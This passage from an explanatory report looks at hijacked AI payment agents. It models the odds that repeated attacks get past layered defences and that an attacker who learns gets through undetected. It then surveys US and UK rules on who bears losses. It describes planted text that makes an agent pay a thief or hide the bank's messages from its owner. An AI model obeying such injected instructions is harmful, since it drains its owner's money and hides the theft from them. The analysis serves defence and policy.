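| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 750 | 52.8% | 7.2% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

With the owner's defences unchanged, the fall in price raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to more than 50%. Two more defences of the same quality would bring it back below 1%. Lohn therefore concludes that a few extra defences can make up for an enormous increase in attacks, but acknowledges that each one may slow the user down or cost money, which limits how many can be added.

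The formula assumes that every attempt is independent. This is probably too pessimistic for now, since the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that an attack that has failed many times is more likely to fail again. The formula also assumes that the defences fail independently, which may be too optimistic. An infostealer that copies the agent's tokens bypasses the spam filter, the model and the payment prompt at once.

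Attackers can also learn. In another of Lohn's models, an attacker who has beaten a defence once can beat it every time, and needs an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts to get past them all. For three defences that each fail 10% of the time, that is 27, far fewer than 750. But each failure could expose the attacker. If someone notices 5% of attempts, the attacker has about a 25% chance of getting through undetected. If they notice 10%, the chance is about 6%.

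This makes an owner's limits more valuable than they appear in the table. Criminals can practise on their own Muse accounts, but not against a particular owner's spending cap or habit of checking payments.

### Who pays when the agent pays a thief?

In the United States, the owner's chance of a refund may depend on how the thief made the payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover payments from consumers' bank accounts. Under these rules, according to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit.

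A thief who steals the owner's login details and uses them directly meets that test, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, from the American regulator for consumer finance. When someone steals a card or login code, Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out how much the owner can lose:

- Up to $50, if the owner tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.
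- Up to $500, if the owner takes longer but tells the bank within 60 days of the statement that shows the first bad payment.
- Everything taken after those 60 days, if the bank shows that earlier notice would have prevented it.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, but an owner who let the agent handle the bank's messages could miss the deadline, particularly if an intruder had told the agent to hide them.

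The owner is worse off if planted text makes the agent itself pay. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave an agent credentials to make payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. On that reading, the owner bears the loss until they tell the bank they have withdrawn permission. Goodwin discusses agents that exceed their instructions, so a court might treat a hijacked agent differently. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear how existing protections apply to agent payments.

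Credit cards give an owner more ways to recover the money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says a cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments is usually limited to $50. Goodwin thinks a payment by an agent arguably counts as authorised here too, but consumers can also dispute goods that never arrive, and the seller then usually bears the loss. For an agent that shops, a credit card is therefore safer than a bank connection and just as useful. Businesses have less protection, because a business can be held to a payment it never authorised if its bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith.

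An owner could also seek compensation from the company that runs the agent. Visa requires such companies to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits and keep records, but Goodwin says the outcome of these disputes will depend on the facts of each case.

In the United Kingdom, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects who bears a loss to depend on the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which cover consent, the customer's duty to follow the bank's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments. The UK also has refund rules for people tricked into sending money themselves. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA Regulatory Priorities for Payment Firms 2026* puts the maximum refund at £85,000 per claim, split equally between the sending and receiving firms.

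Freshfields (2026), another law firm, found no guidance on fraudulent payments made through an agent and suggests that regulators might borrow from those refund rules. The comparison is imperfect, because the thief has deceived the agent and the owner may know nothing about it. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British payment firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). In July the UK government asked in its *Modernising payment services consultation* whether the rules on consent and liability should change (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*).

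Refunds protect the owner but take nothing back from the thief. They reduce the thief's profit only by giving banks a reason to block more payments. British firms can delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours, and because the receiving firm pays half of the refund, it has a reason to look for money mules among its customers. Banks can also protect themselves by refusing to let customers use their cards or logins with agents, which Goodwin says American banks may do. That would stop a thief from making the agent pay, but the owner would have to go back to paying in person.
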